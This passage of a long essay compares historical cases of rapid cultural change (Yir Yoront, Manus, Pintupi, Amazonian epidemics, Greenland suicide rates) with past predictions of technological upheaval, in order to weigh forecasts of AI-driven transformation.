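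The stone axe was a totem of the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan. European goods belonged to a clan associated with corpses, because ghosts and Europeans were both white and linked with death. A steel axe seemed to belong to both clans, and no myth settled which was right. Sharp thought people were beginning to suspect that the myths were wrong. He predicted that they would abandon their totemic beliefs and that their whole culture would then collapse, as he believed had happened to groups further south.

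Sharp admitted that he could not separate the axe's effects from those of other changes at the time. Even so, few cases come closer to showing the effect of technology alone. The mission kept out guns, alcohol and epidemics, and a government reserve kept settlers off the land. The Yir Yoront had suffered violence earlier, including a fight in 1864 in which cattlemen killed about thirty people, but nobody Sharp interviewed seventy years later mentioned the fight.

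### The collapse that did not happen

John Taylor, an anthropologist who had read Sharp as a student, went to find out what had become of these people. He worked at Edward River, a settlement the Anglican Church founded in 1938, where some of the Yir Yoront lived with neighbouring peoples whom Sharp had also studied. In his doctoral thesis, Taylor (1984) compared life there between 1968 and 1975 with the older way of life, which he reconstructed from people's memories and the work of earlier anthropologists.

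The old beliefs seem to have survived, although mission records suggested that Christianity had replaced them. By 1967, when the state government took over the settlement, the church had baptised some 270 people in a community of about 280. Taylor reports in *Goods and Gods* that church attendance fell sharply soon afterwards, and that adults and children could recite their main totems without hesitation. Women still borrowed axes from the men, who owned them.

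The people of Edward River had changed their myths to account for the modern world. In one story that Taylor recorded in 1969, the ancestors tried to learn reading and writing from God, found it too hard, and gave back the books and guns in return for spears. People also added a few sentences to an older myth about a burning hut to explain all the races of humankind. If they knew no story about something foreign, they assumed that white people had one. When alcohol caused trouble, they said they did not yet have its story and so did not know how to use it.

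They changed their rituals as well. They used to abandon any hut in which someone had died, but they could not do this with the solid houses that the government supplied, so they created a "house opening" ceremony. It drew on older mourning customs, scenes from the initiation dances and dances modelled on those of the Torres Strait Islanders. They held the last great initiation in 1946, and they stopped performing rites to increase wild food once the settlement's store sold most of what they ate.

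In 1971 one of Taylor's closest informants flew to Brisbane, his first visit to a large city. He asked whether people had made the tall buildings, and Taylor assured him that they had. As they drove over a huge steel bridge, he asked its name. It was the Story Bridge, named after a local dignitary, but he thought the name meant that it came from an ancestral story. He decided that it must have grown up like a mangrove, and he was at ease again and no longer puzzled by the rest of the city.

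Taylor traces the mistake to Sharp's theory of totems. Sharp had listed more than 220 totems for one clan of about 40 people. If the other clans had as many, there would have been about 5,000 in all, a nearly complete catalogue of the world with no room for foreign goods. Taylor argues that totems are labels for events in the myths that give each clan its claim to land, so the system can leave most things out. He thinks the anxiety Sharp saw came from a short-lived problem of securing a regular supply of European goods, which people solved by inviting the Anglicans to build a mission.

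Taylor's account is the better guide to what happened to the beliefs, because he could observe the outcome. But his evidence comes from Edward River, and the rest of the Yir Yoront lived in a larger, more mixed settlement 65 kilometres to the south. A culture can also survive while its people do badly, and Taylor reports widespread alcohol abuse, fights that fairly often ended in killing, and neglect of children and old people. He does not try to explain these problems, but says that tradition had no remedy for them.

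### Mead's argument for changing everything at once

The anthropologist Margaret Mead drew a more hopeful lesson from Manus, an island north of New Guinea. In 1928 she studied Peri, a village of stilt houses above a lagoon. She returned for six months in 1953 and described the changes in *New Lives for Old* (1956), according to a memoir of her life published by the National Academy of Sciences (2024).

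During the Second World War, the American army built a large base on Manus. According to the Kirkus Reviews summary of *New Lives for Old*, the soldiers impressed the islanders with their generosity and concern for individuals. From 1946, a local leader named Paliau led a movement to remake village life. The people of Peri built a new village on land, cut back the costly exchanges at marriages and deaths, and ran their affairs through public meetings.

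Mead concluded that a rapid and complete change can be easier than a gradual one. Habits support each other, so people who adopt one new practice still live among old ones that conflict with it. For example, a villager who earns wages but owes everything to relatives may satisfy neither the employer nor the family. If the whole community changes its houses, work, marriages and politics together, the new habits can support each other. Nobody is left to enforce the old rules, and parents and children learn the new ones at the same time.

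The steel axe fits the first half of this argument, because a single new object disturbed trade, rank and belief while everything else stayed in place. But Edward River is evidence against the second half, because people there changed piece by piece over decades and kept their marriage system much as Sharp had described it.

Mead's case is also weaker because the change was less sudden than it looked. The Manus had lived under German and then Australian rule for decades before the war, and many young men had worked for Europeans before Mead first arrived. The Texas A&M University Libraries catalogue nonetheless describes the Manus as a "Stone Age culture" that the war "catapulted" towards modern civilisation.

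Later anthropologists also found that the break with the past was confused and incomplete. Theodore Schwartz, who worked on Manus with Mead in 1953, wrote in his 1962 history of Paliau's movement that some villagers threw away their possessions in 1947 because they expected their dead to return with shiploads of European goods. James and Achsah Carrier, who worked on the nearby island of Ponam from the late 1970s, found that people still held large ceremonial exchanges and relied heavily on money from relatives working elsewhere.

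Mead's admirers point out that the islanders wanted the change. The anthropologist Roger Sandall wrote that the great majority recognised that their old culture was unsuited to modern life. Their willingness is probably the most important feature of the case, and it makes the effect of speed hard to judge. A community that chooses a new way of life, under its own leader, may do well whether it moves quickly or slowly. Manus shows that fast change can go fairly well, but one such village is not enough to show that it usually goes better than slow change.

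### Nine people from the Gibson Desert

In October 1984 a Pintupi family of two mothers and seven teenage children met settler society for the first time. They had lived by hunting and gathering in Australia's Gibson Desert, moving between waterholes with spears, spear throwers and boomerangs. They did not know that Europeans had colonised the continent, but their diet already included many rabbits, which Europeans had brought to Australia.

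After the children's father died, the family travelled south towards smoke that they hoped came from relatives. They met two campers, but a misunderstanding over a shotgun frightened both sides away. People from the new Pintupi settlement of Kiwirrkurra then followed the family's tracks and found them. The trackers promised plenty of food, and water that came out of pipes. The idea astonished Yalti, one of the daughters.

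The trackers were also relatives. According to a BBC article archived by the website News Sniffer, the closest of them had often talked about family members still in the bush. The Australian (2014) describes Kiwirrkurra at the time as a few rough shelters around a water bore, with one permanent white resident. Many of its people had grown up as nomads and first met Europeans as children or adults. The newcomers could therefore learn about money, cars and shops in their own language, from people who had once had to learn the same things.

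Most of the family stayed, but one of the four brothers, Piyiti, went back to the desert in 1986. The other three brothers and all three sisters became painters whose work sells internationally. Shark Island's documentary *The Last Nomads of Pintupi* follows the five surviving members from New York to the desert in search of a missing brother.

This is the clearest evidence that individual people can learn a radically different way of life. The family had lived by foraging as completely as any people in the modern record, and within a few years they could live in a town and earn money from strangers. But nine people are a small sample, and seven of them were teenagers, who usually learn new ways more easily than older adults. They also arrived in good health and joined a community that wanted them.

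### Deaths after contact in Amazonia

Most contacts have gone far worse, mainly because of disease. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) starts from the premise that colonisation destroyed about three-quarters of the known indigenous societies in Brazil and over 95 per cent of their total population. It then uses census records to examine what happened to the societies that survived.

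In 24 groups with good records, the population fell by an average of 43 per cent after peaceful contact and reached its lowest point about nine years later. Many groups had already shrunk before contact. In 22 groups with earlier estimates, the population some decades before had been, on average, 5.5 times its size at contact. Most surviving groups then grew quickly, often by about 4 per cent a year, although some of the growth came from migration and from groups joining together. At that rate, a group that had lost 43 per cent would regain its size at contact in about 14 years, but would need nearly 60 years to reach 5.5 times that size.

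The causes of death are clearer in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015). The paper compiles records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008, which together killed more than 11,000 people. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three-quarters of the outbreaks. In the median epidemic, 32 people died in a population of 180, and the worst epidemic killed 97 per cent of the population.

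Epidemics became less deadly the longer a society had been in contact with outsiders. Walker and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of people who died, m, against the number of years since contact, t:

m = 0.26·exp(−0.036t)

The curve begins at 26 per cent and halves about every 19 years. It explains only about a fifth of the variation, so a society's actual losses could be far above or below it. Death rates also fell by calendar year, with the predicted rate for a newly contacted society dropping from 24 per cent in 1963 to 10 per cent in 2015.

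Researchers disagree about why the toll was so high. One explanation is that Native Amazonians have low genetic diversity, which may leave a population more vulnerable to unfamiliar germs. Another is that nobody had caught these diseases in childhood, so everyone fell ill together and no one could fetch food or look after the children. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes a wider dispute, in which some scholars blame war, killings, poor sanitation and falling birth rates as much as the germs.

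Walker and colleagues could not test the genetic explanation directly, but they argue that survival improved too fast for genes to explain all of it. Kim Hill, one of the three, had also seen the effects of medical care. Missionaries and anthropologists gave antibiotics and food to a band of 25 Ache foragers contacted in 1978, and one person died. A missionary family cared continuously for another Ache group of 35, contacted in 1979, and nobody died. At the study's average epidemic death rate of 25 per cent, about 15 of these 60 people would have died. By contrast, missionaries looked after the newly contacted Yora of Peru for up to six months and then went on leave, and dozens of people died within a few weeks.

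These few cases come from one researcher's experience, but they indicate that many of the deaths were avoidable. The foragers who received care encountered the same outsiders and new goods as those who did not.

### The rise of suicide in Greenland

The harm in Greenland took longer to appear. Denmark had ruled the island since 1721, so the Inuit there had known Europeans for more than two centuries before Denmark began modernising it quickly in the 1950s, building infrastructure and bringing in many skilled Danish workers. The share of the population living in villages of fewer than 500 people fell from 68 per cent in 1951 to 15 per cent in 2010.

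Suicide had been rare. The table's figures up to 1964 come from *Time trend by region of suicides and suicidal thoughts among Greenland Inuit* (Bjerregaard and Larsen, 2015), and the later ones come from *Time trends and geographical patterns in suicide among Greenland Inuit* (Seidler, Tolstrup and colleagues, 2023).

| Period | Suicides per 100,000 Inuit per year |
|---|---|
| 1901–1930 | 2.4 |
| 1955–1959 | 0 |
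| 1960–1964 | 14.4 |
| 1970–1974 | 28.7 |
| 1980–1984 | 100.0 |
| 1985–1989 | 120.5 |
| 2000–2004 | 94.7 |
| 2015–2018 | 81.3 |

The rate has fallen by about a third since its peak but is still among the highest in the world. Young men have been at the greatest risk. Between 1970 and 2018, the rate for men aged 20 to 24 was 387 per 100,000.

The rise in suicide began as the generations who had grown up after 1950 came of age. Bjerregaard and Larsen call it reasonable to think that modernisation caused the increase, but say the mechanism is unknown. One possible mechanism is heavy drinking by adults, together with the abuse and neglect of children in their homes. In Greenland's health surveys, people who had experienced alcohol problems and sexual abuse in childhood had up to four times the odds of recent suicidal thoughts. Average drinking has since declined without a matching fall in suicide,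 but people who grew up when drinking was heaviest may still be affected.

Other researchers emphasise colonial rule and the loss of Inuit culture, or poor access to schools and jobs. Bjerregaard and Larsen add that suicide may have become more acceptable as a response to trouble. These explanations can all be partly right, because colonial disruption could have contributed to the drinking, and the drinking to the harm done to children.

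Regional differences suggest that the danger was greatest during the change to modern life, and lasted longest where people lost the old way of life without getting most of the benefits of the new one. The capital, Nuuk, should have the highest rate if modern life itself were the main cause. Its rate was among the highest in the early 1980s, at more than 150 per 100,000, but then fell to around 60. In remote East Greenland, which modernised later and has fewer jobs and services, the rate in 2015–2018 was three times the national average. East Greenland has only about 3,100 people, so a few deaths can change its rate a great deal, but the gap has lasted for decades.

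### Technology, disease and conquest

None of these histories isolates the effect of new technology, but comparing them indicates which harms had other causes. Infections caused most of the deaths in Amazonia, and care and food could prevent many of those deaths. Tools alone did not cause deaths on anything like this scale among the Yir Yoront in the 1930s, when the mission was keeping epidemics away.

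Loss of land and freedom may explain some of what Sharp blamed on the collapse of belief. The demoralised groups he saw to the south lived on cattle stations or at the edges of towns, on land settlers had taken over. Ranchers in the region had abducted people for labour and shot others. The bush Yir Yoront also had steel axes, but they still had their land, and their beliefs survived.

Technology could still do harm through the terms on which people obtained it. *The Revolution of the Ax*, an essay on iron tools in South America, describes how the Mojos of Bolivia, formerly peaceful farmers, captured slaves to trade to the Spanish for axes and knives. It also argues that once people knew iron, they could not return to stone. A community that needs tools it cannot make depends on whoever supplies them. The Yir Yoront's supplier often gave axes away, but older men still disliked depending on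 a missionary's moods.

Greenland is the hardest case in which to separate the harm caused by the speed of change from the harm caused by the people in charge of it. Housing, wages, schools, alcohol and Danish administration arrived together, and no comparable Inuit population modernised at the same speed under a government of its own choosing, so the figures cannot show how much harm came from each.

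### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some of the worst features of these encounters need not recur. An AI-driven transformation would not expose whole populations to measles for the first time, and it would not necessarily involve one people seizing another's land. Most people today can also read, and many can vote, so they have ways to learn about a change and influence it that the Yir Yoront did not have.

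In another respect these peoples were better placed than we would be, because millions of people already knew how to live in the society they joined. The Pintupi family had relatives to explain taps and money, the people of Manus had watched American soldiers, and the visitor to Brisbane had Taylor beside him in the car. Nobody yet lives in the world that AI might make. AI systems might explain new inventions to us, but no person could tell us from experience what it is like to grow old there, or which of its habits turn out to be harmful.

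Outsiders also supported many of the newcomers. The store at Edward River sold food grown elsewhere, and Ache patients received antibiotics from an industry they had no part in running. If all of humanity changed together, there would be no larger society to support it. Mead might have seen an advantage in everyone learning the new habits at once, but mistakes would also affect everyone.

The modern world of 1984 was also fairly stable. Someone who learned to drive or shop that year could use the same skills ten years later. In Cotra's forecast, the world would keep changing very fast, so a person who had adapted to life in 2035 might have to start again well before 2050.

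## Earlier predictions of a break with the past

Cotra's comparison is older than modern AI. Since about 1900, several well-known writers have argued that their age was breaking with the past as sharply as the first farmers did, and some gave dates or rates of change that we can now check. Samuel Madden, an Irish clergyman writing in 1733, made the opposite mistake of expecting too little change.

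### A twentieth century without new machines

Madden's *Memoirs of the Twentieth Century* consists of letters from British diplomats in the 1990s, which a spirit has supposedly carried back to 1728. In the letters, Britain under George VI controls the oceans and world trade, while the Jesuits, a Catholic order, control parts of four continents (Pearl, *Futuristic Fiction, Utopia, and Satire in the Age of the Enlightenment*, 2023). People still sail in ships with cannon and fight with swords and muskets (Semafor, *AI will be weirder than we can imagine*, 2023). The nearest thing to a new power over nature is a ritual from Lapland that parts the clouds and lets sunshine onto three acres of a garden.

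Madden was using the future to satirise his own day, not strictly forecasting, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Madden, Samuel*, and he destroyed most of the book's thousand copies. Still, he knew that discoveries could change the world. In his preface, available in Madden and Gillick's *Memoirs of the Twentieth Century* (2010), he compares himself with the people who discovered printing, telescopes and the circulation of the blood. But expecting discoveries in general did not help him imagine any in particular, even though Thomas Newcomen's steam engines had already been pumping water out of British mines for about twenty years.

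A forecast that the future will resemble the present can therefore be as wrong as a forecast of upheaval. Madden's wars, treaties and religious quarrels would have been familiar to a reader in the real 1990s, but he did not foresee the machines or anything that people did with them.

### Henry Adams and the American of 2000

The American historian Henry Adams expected far more of the year 2000. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), he estimated that the power people obtained from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A traveller in 1905 could cross the ocean on a steamer with 30,000 horsepower, and halving that every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. At that rate, power grows about a thousandfold in a century, and Adams assumed that the growth would continue.

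He wrote that, on this basis, every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power" and would think in ways no earlier mind could imagine. The nineteenth century would seem as childlike to them as the fourth.

World energy use in fact grew about tenfold in the twentieth century. Americans in 2000 had nuclear power stations, but they still paid for electricity, lived under a constitution written in 1787 and read Dickens for pleasure. But Adams was right to reject the earlier forecast, shared by the philosopher John Stuart Mill and many of his contemporaries, that growth would give way to a stationary period. Adams noted that people who were elderly in the 1840s died believing this.

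In 1909 he tried a stricter formula, in an essay later printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He supposed that the length of each phase of human thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the phase before it. A religious phase of 90,000 years was followed by a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An electrical phase would then last about 17 years (√300), and the phase after that about four. Thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000, the same calculation would give about 2025.

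The formula's result depends on the unit of time. If the 300 years are counted as 3,600 months, the square root is 60 months, or five years, and if they are counted as three centuries, it is about 173 years. Since the rule can produce almost any date, the second date's coincidence with recent progress in AI has no value as evidence. Adams offered the rule as an illustration and left the real formula to physicists.

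### Born in the middle of history

The economist Kenneth Boulding, born in 1910, wrote that "almost as much has happened since I was born as happened before," and that the world had changed as much in his lifetime as it had between Julius Caesar's day and his birth. His evidence was that, for many statistical series, the total over all of history reached its halfway point within living memory.

This is what steady growth looks like at any date. If the amount people produce each year grows at a rate g for long enough, the running total also grows at the rate g, and it stood at half its present size

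T = ln 2 ÷ g

years ago, which is one doubling time. At 1.3 per cent a year, half of everything ever produced dates from the last 53 years. The midpoint moves forward as time passes, so someone born a century later could make Boulding's claim just as truthfully. It would mark a special moment only if growth itself had become faster.

Boulding called the change a "second great transition", comparable with the one from "precivilized" to civilised society. *Boulding Cites Passage To 'Post Civilization Era'* (Sutin, 1961), a student newspaper's account of a lecture, reports him as saying that cities, national defence, poverty and exploitation were all changing, and that national defence "as a social system ended in 1945". Extreme poverty has since fallen sharply, but more people than ever live in cities, and states still have armies.

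Boulding set no date for the end of the transition and did not think it inevitable. He warned that war, population growth or technology could delay it for thousands of years (Kenworthy 1975, *Kenneth Boulding speaks*). To support his case, he estimated that about a quarter of all the people who had ever lived were alive in his day, which was far too high. Demographers now estimate that well over 100 billion people have been born, so even today's 8.3 billion are only about 7 per cent of the total.

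### Toffler's diagnosis of future shock

The American journalist Alvin Toffler brought Boulding's claim to a mass audience. Toffler, in *Future Shock* (1970), quotes it alongside several comparisons with the Stone Age. The physicist George Thomson, for instance, thought the nearest parallel to the present was "the invention of agriculture in the neolithic age". Toffler divides the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each:

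| Lifetimes | What people had or did |
|---|---|
| First 650 | Lived in caves |
| Last 70 | Could use writing to communicate across generations |
| Last 6 | Saw printed words in large numbers |
| Last 2 | Had the electric motor somewhere in the world |
| The 800th | Developed most of the goods in daily use |

He worried mainly about whether people could live with such rapid change. He used the term "future shock" for the stress and disorientation people feel when too much changes in too short a time. It resembles the culture shock of a traveller abroad, except that there is no familiar society to return to. He believed many people already suffered from it, and that society faced "a massive adaptational breakdown" unless people learned to control the pace of change.

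Toffler warned readers not to take his dates and predictions too literally. He wrote that economies were taking less and less time to double in size. The economies of 21 rich countries had grown by 4.5 to 5 per cent a year between 1960 and 1968, which doubles output in about 15 years. But growth in rich economies slowed in the 1970s, and at their more recent pace of about 2 per cent a year, output takes 35 years to double. Toffler's own figures for France suggest that the post-war years were not typical. French industrial output rose by only 5 per cent between 1910 and 1939, and then by about 220 per cent between 1948 and 1965.

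Toffler also reported that the world's urban population was growing by 6.5 per cent a year and would double within eleven years, but the doubling took nearly thirty. At that rate, the urban population would have grown from roughly 1.35 billion in 1970 to more than today's entire world population by about 2000.

No general breakdown followed. In *50 years later*, the futurist Ross Dawson concludes that people are "considerably more adaptable than we thought". But economic growth, at least, did not accelerate as Toffler expected, so people in rich countries had less change to adapt to than he had in mind, which weakens Dawson's conclusion. In Greenland, where life did change very fast, the suicide rate was rising steeply when Toffler's book came out, although Danish rule and alcohol make it hard to blame the speed of change alone.

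### Vinge's thirty years

Adams and Toffler mostly extended existing trends. By 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good had suggested a new cause, a machine that could surpass people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that people would build the first such machine in the twentieth century, though none was built by then.

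In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that humans would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge based the date largely on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted an estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the computers of the time could be ten billion times too weak. Vinge said that if his prediction failed, engineers would be unable to automate increasingly complex chip design, hardware would stop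 improving in the early 2000s, and no runaway would follow.

Vinge thought that creating an intelligence greater than ours would bring a change as great as the appearance of humans. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, while people can test ideas in their heads, and a greater intelligence might improve on us by a similar margin. He concluded that people could not forecast events beyond this point, which he called the Singularity. A reply in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* objected that even ants can predict some of what people do.

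The *Vernor Vinge* page on Boys Who Cried AI, written by anonymous critics, lists his prediction as wrong because 2023 passed without superhuman intelligence, but it omits his outer limit of 2030. At the end of 2026, AI systems outdo leading specialists at some of the hardest intellectual work, including parts of research mathematics, and they do a growing share of the work of improving AI. They are not better than people at everything, and the human era has not ended. Vinge was too early if he meant full superiority by 2023, but his outer limit has not passed, and he looks much closer to right about superhuman intelligence than most of his critics expected.

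### Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He argued that progress speeds up because people use each generation of technology to build the next. When one method reaches its limits, he wrote, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He found that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by its end. He estimated that the rate of progress for technology as a whole doubles every decade.

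His totals follow if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end:

| Period | Rate (2000 = 1) | Years of progress | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2010 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 2011–2020 | 4 | 40 | 60 |
| 2021–2025 | 8 | 40 | 100 |
| 2026–2030 | 8 | 40 | 140 |
| 2031–2090 | 16 to 512 | 10,080 | 10,220 |
| 2091–2100 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 20,460 |

If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total for the century is about 14,800 years, so the method of counting matters less than the assumption that the rate doubles. Half the progress comes in the last decade, but a century's worth should have happened by about now.

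Kurzweil also made a shorter-term prediction that can now be checked. In *Reinventing humanity*, he estimated that the achievements of the twentieth century amounted to about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and he expected another 20 years' worth by 2014. The changes from 2000 to 2014 should therefore have matched those of the whole previous century. On most measures of human life, they fell far short. World life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century, from the low thirties to about 66, but rose by only about five more years by 2014. Kurzweil could reply that he meant technology, and computers did improve enormously. But he presented the rate as the pace of technical progress overall and said that it would transform every part of life.

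The claim is hard to settle because progress has no unit, so nobody can say how many years of it a vaccine or a search engine represents. Kurzweil's 20,000 years also differ from the 10,000 in Cotra's comparison. He counts years at the fast pace of the year 2000, while Cotra compares the future with what people did over 10,000 mostly slow years. Long Now's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of one of his talks, blurs this difference by equating the next 90 years with the last 10,000. By Kurzweil's own figures, people would have matched most of the technical progress of the past within a few decades of 2000.

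### Robert Gordon's century of change

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argued that daily life in the United States changed more between 1870 and 1970 than it has since. Most American homes in 1870 had no running water, indoor toilet or electricity. Gordon cites an 1880s estimate that a housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying water. By 1970 nearly every home had running water and electricity, most families had a car and a television, and jet airliners crossed the country in a few hours. An American from 2016 could have lived in a 1970 house without much trouble.

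Life expectancy follows the same pattern. In the United States it rose by about 21 years between 1900 and 1950, but by only about nine between 1950 and 2000.

Gordon also measured growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital cannot explain. Economists use it as a rough guide to innovation. It averaged about 1.9 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and 0.6 per cent from 1970 to 1994. Computers and the internet helped raise it to 1.0 per cent over the next decade, but it fell to 0.4 per cent between 2004 and 2014. He argues that the slowdown came because many of the great improvements can happen only once. After a house has running water, a better tap adds little, and airliners today fly no faster than those of the late 1950s.

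Critics object that economic statistics leave out the value of free services such as online maps. Gordon answers that they left out even more of the earlier gains, including the value of children's lives saved by clean water. A more serious limit is that he studied only the United States. Hundreds of millions of people in China got electricity, piped water and paid work off the farm only after 1970, so their century of greatest change overlaps little with the American one.

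For rich countries, though, Gordon's evidence counts heavily against Toffler and Kurzweil, who expected life to change faster and faster after 1970. It partly supports people who described great change in the years before then. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell said at 82, in a talk printed in *Six Autobiographical Talks*, that the world had changed in his lifetime "as much as in any equal period of human history, if not more". He was born in 1872, so his life to that point fell within Gordon's special century.

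Gordon, like Toffler, assumed that the pace of recent decades would continue. He expected US output per hour to grow by only about 1.2 per cent a year until 2040, and thought AI would change the economy gradually. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but the faster growth of 1994 to 2004 began only a few years later.

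### Do such predictions always fail?

People often dismiss forecasts like Cotra's by pointing to this record. Someone has announced a great break with the past in almost every generation since Adams, and ordinary life has continued. This is a good reason to distrust forecasters who offer only a rising curve and a feeling that the present is special.

But predictions have erred in both directions. Mill expected growth to stop, and it sped up. Madden included none of the machines invented over the next 260 years. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted the growth in output fairly accurately but overestimated how much leisure people would take. Anyone in Britain in 1780 who assumed that bold predictions always fail would also have been misled, because the fastest growth in history up to that time was about to begin.

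The sample is also small. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never yet happened. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

1 ÷ (n + 2)

Five of the predictions above have clearly failed: Adams's for 1921 and for 2000, Good's machine, Toffler's breakdown and Kurzweil's for 2014. The rule gives the next one a chance of one in seven, or about 14 per cent. That is low, but high enough to take seriously when the change would be the largest since the ice age. The figure depends on which predictions we count and on treating them all as repeated trials of the same thing.

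The main weakness of the argument is that these predictions were of different kinds. Adams, Toffler and Kurzweil believed that an acceleration already under way would continue, so slower growth counts directly against them. Good and Vinge made a conditional claim, that progress would speed up greatly once machines could do the intellectual work of making better machines. Their dates were guesses about when this would begin. A missed date shows that the guess was poor, but not what would happen once the machines existed. Any prediction that dates a one-time event too early will fail, even if it is right about the cause. Inventors predicted and attempted powered flight for generations before the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

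Explosives show how a new cause can overturn a trend. Adams expected bombs to double in force every ten years and so be 16 times as powerful in 1945 as in 1905, a forecast chemists might well have called reckless. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and less than seven years later the United States used a bomb with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, more than a thousand times as powerful as any used before it. Nobody could have told from the record of chemical explosives, however long, whether a nuclear bomb would work.

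AI is a new cause of growth, because no earlier period of growth had machines that could do original research. The historical record is more useful as a guide to what happens after an invention. For half a century computing improved faster than almost any technology in history, yet daily life in the United States changed more slowly than it had when homes were getting plumbing and electricity. Anyone who expects AI to change daily life faster has to explain how faster thinking would speed up the parts of life that faster computing did not.

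## Two historians' forecasts: Ian Morris and Yuval Noah Harari

Kurzweil counted years of progress without saying how to measure one. Ian Morris, an archaeologist and historian at Stanford University, has built a measure that goes back 16,000 years and used it to project the twenty-first century. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues, without such a measure, that beings of a different kind may take over running the world.

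### How Morris scores a society

Morris wanted to settle an argument about when and why Western countries became more powerful than Eastern ones. He thought historians were talking past each other, partly because they seldom put numbers on their claims. Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, scored both regions on their ability to "master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done". The index has four parts:

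- energy capture, meaning all the energy a person uses per day as food, fuel and materials
- organisation, which he estimates from the size of the largest city
- war-making capacity
- information technology, which includes how many people can read, write and count.

Morris gives each part a maximum of 250 points because he saw no reason to favour any of them. The region with the highest value in 2000 gets all 250. Tokyo, for example, was the largest city in 2000, with 26.7 million people, so one point stands for 106,800 residents. The West gets 156 points for New York's 16.7 million people in 2000 and 62 for London's 6.6 million in 1900.

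The scores describe the most developed part of each region. In the West, that part had moved from the eastern Mediterranean to North America by 2000. We can learn little from the scores about the typical person of the time.

| Western scores | Energy capture | Largest city | War-making | Information technology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 5000 BCE | 8.72 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 8.76 |
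| 100 CE | 33.78 | 9.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 43.30 |
| 700 | 27.24 | 1.17 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 28.47 |
| 1800 | 41.41 | 8.43 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50.63 |
| 1900 | 100.25 | 61.80 | 5.00 | 3.19 | 170.24 |
| 2000 | 250.00 | 156.37 | 250.00 | 250.00 | 906.37 |

Energy capture per person rose 57-fold over the whole period. Energy capture accounts for the entire ice age score, because foragers had no cities and their weapons and records were too simple to count.

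Morris accepts that the scores are bound to be wrong in detail. He argues that they are probably within 10 per cent of the truth and certainly within 20, since errors of 20 per cent would put ancient Rome almost level with industrial Japan in 1900. He also stresses that a higher score does not make a society better or its people happier.

### Four times as much change

Morris extended his scores for the past into the future by assuming that the growth of the twentieth century would continue. In a 2013 talk, *The Measure of Civilization* (Carnegie Council), he said that the East would then catch up with the West in 2103, at about 5,000 points. The West had gained about 900 points between the ice age and 2000, so he called the next 4,000 "four times as much change". In *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), he said it would be nine times as much, but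 4,000 divided by 900 is about 4.4.

Morris describes the projection as linear, but if the Western score kept rising at its twentieth-century pace of 736 points per century, it would reach only about 1,660 by 2103, not 5,000. The East gained fewer points than the West in the twentieth century, so under a linear projection it would never catch up. To reach 5,000, the Western score must keep multiplying at its twentieth-century rate, when it grew 5.3-fold. Morris therefore assumes growth by ratio but measures the result in points, which makes the coming century's change look far larger than that of any earlier century.

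The alternative is to use ratios throughout. One way to compare two periods is to count how many times the score doubles in each:

number of doublings = log₂(final score ÷ starting score)

| Measure of change | 14,000 BCE to 2000 | 2000 to 2103 |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 902 | about 4,100 |
| Final score ÷ starting score | 208 | 5.5 |
| Doublings | 7.7 | 2.5 |

By this count, the century to 2103 would continue the pace of the twentieth century and bring roughly a third as much change as the whole period since the ice age.

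Both counts are valid, but points give odd results for the past. All the change before 1800, including farming, cities, writing and printing, adds up to 46 points, or 5 per cent of the total rise, while the twentieth century accounts for 82 per cent. Between 14,000 and 5000 BCE, people in southwest Asia settled in villages and took up farming. Their score doubled, but it rose by less than five points. Doublings are a better guide to how much ways of life have changed, though points are useful where the total amount matters, as it does for the carbon dioxide from burning fuel.

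The four parts of the total also grew at very different rates in the twentieth century. Energy capture and the size of the largest city each grew about 2.5-fold, while war-making grew 50-fold and information technology 78-fold. If each part continued at its own rate, the total in 2100 would be about 33,000 points, and war-making and information technology would make up 97 per cent of it. The forecast is a weak guide to how people will live, because a change of method can move it from 5,000 points to 33,000.

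To repeat the 208-fold rise since the ice age, the Western score would have to reach about 188,000. At the twentieth century's overall pace, that would take until about 2320. Morris's figures support Cotra's date of 2050 only if the score grows far faster than it did in the twentieth century. Morris considers a constant rate a cautious assumption because growth has been speeding up for thousands of years. But measured by ratio, a constant rate is close to what Cotra calls the mainstream view, in which the next few decades bring roughly as much change as the last few.

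### An economy thirty times larger

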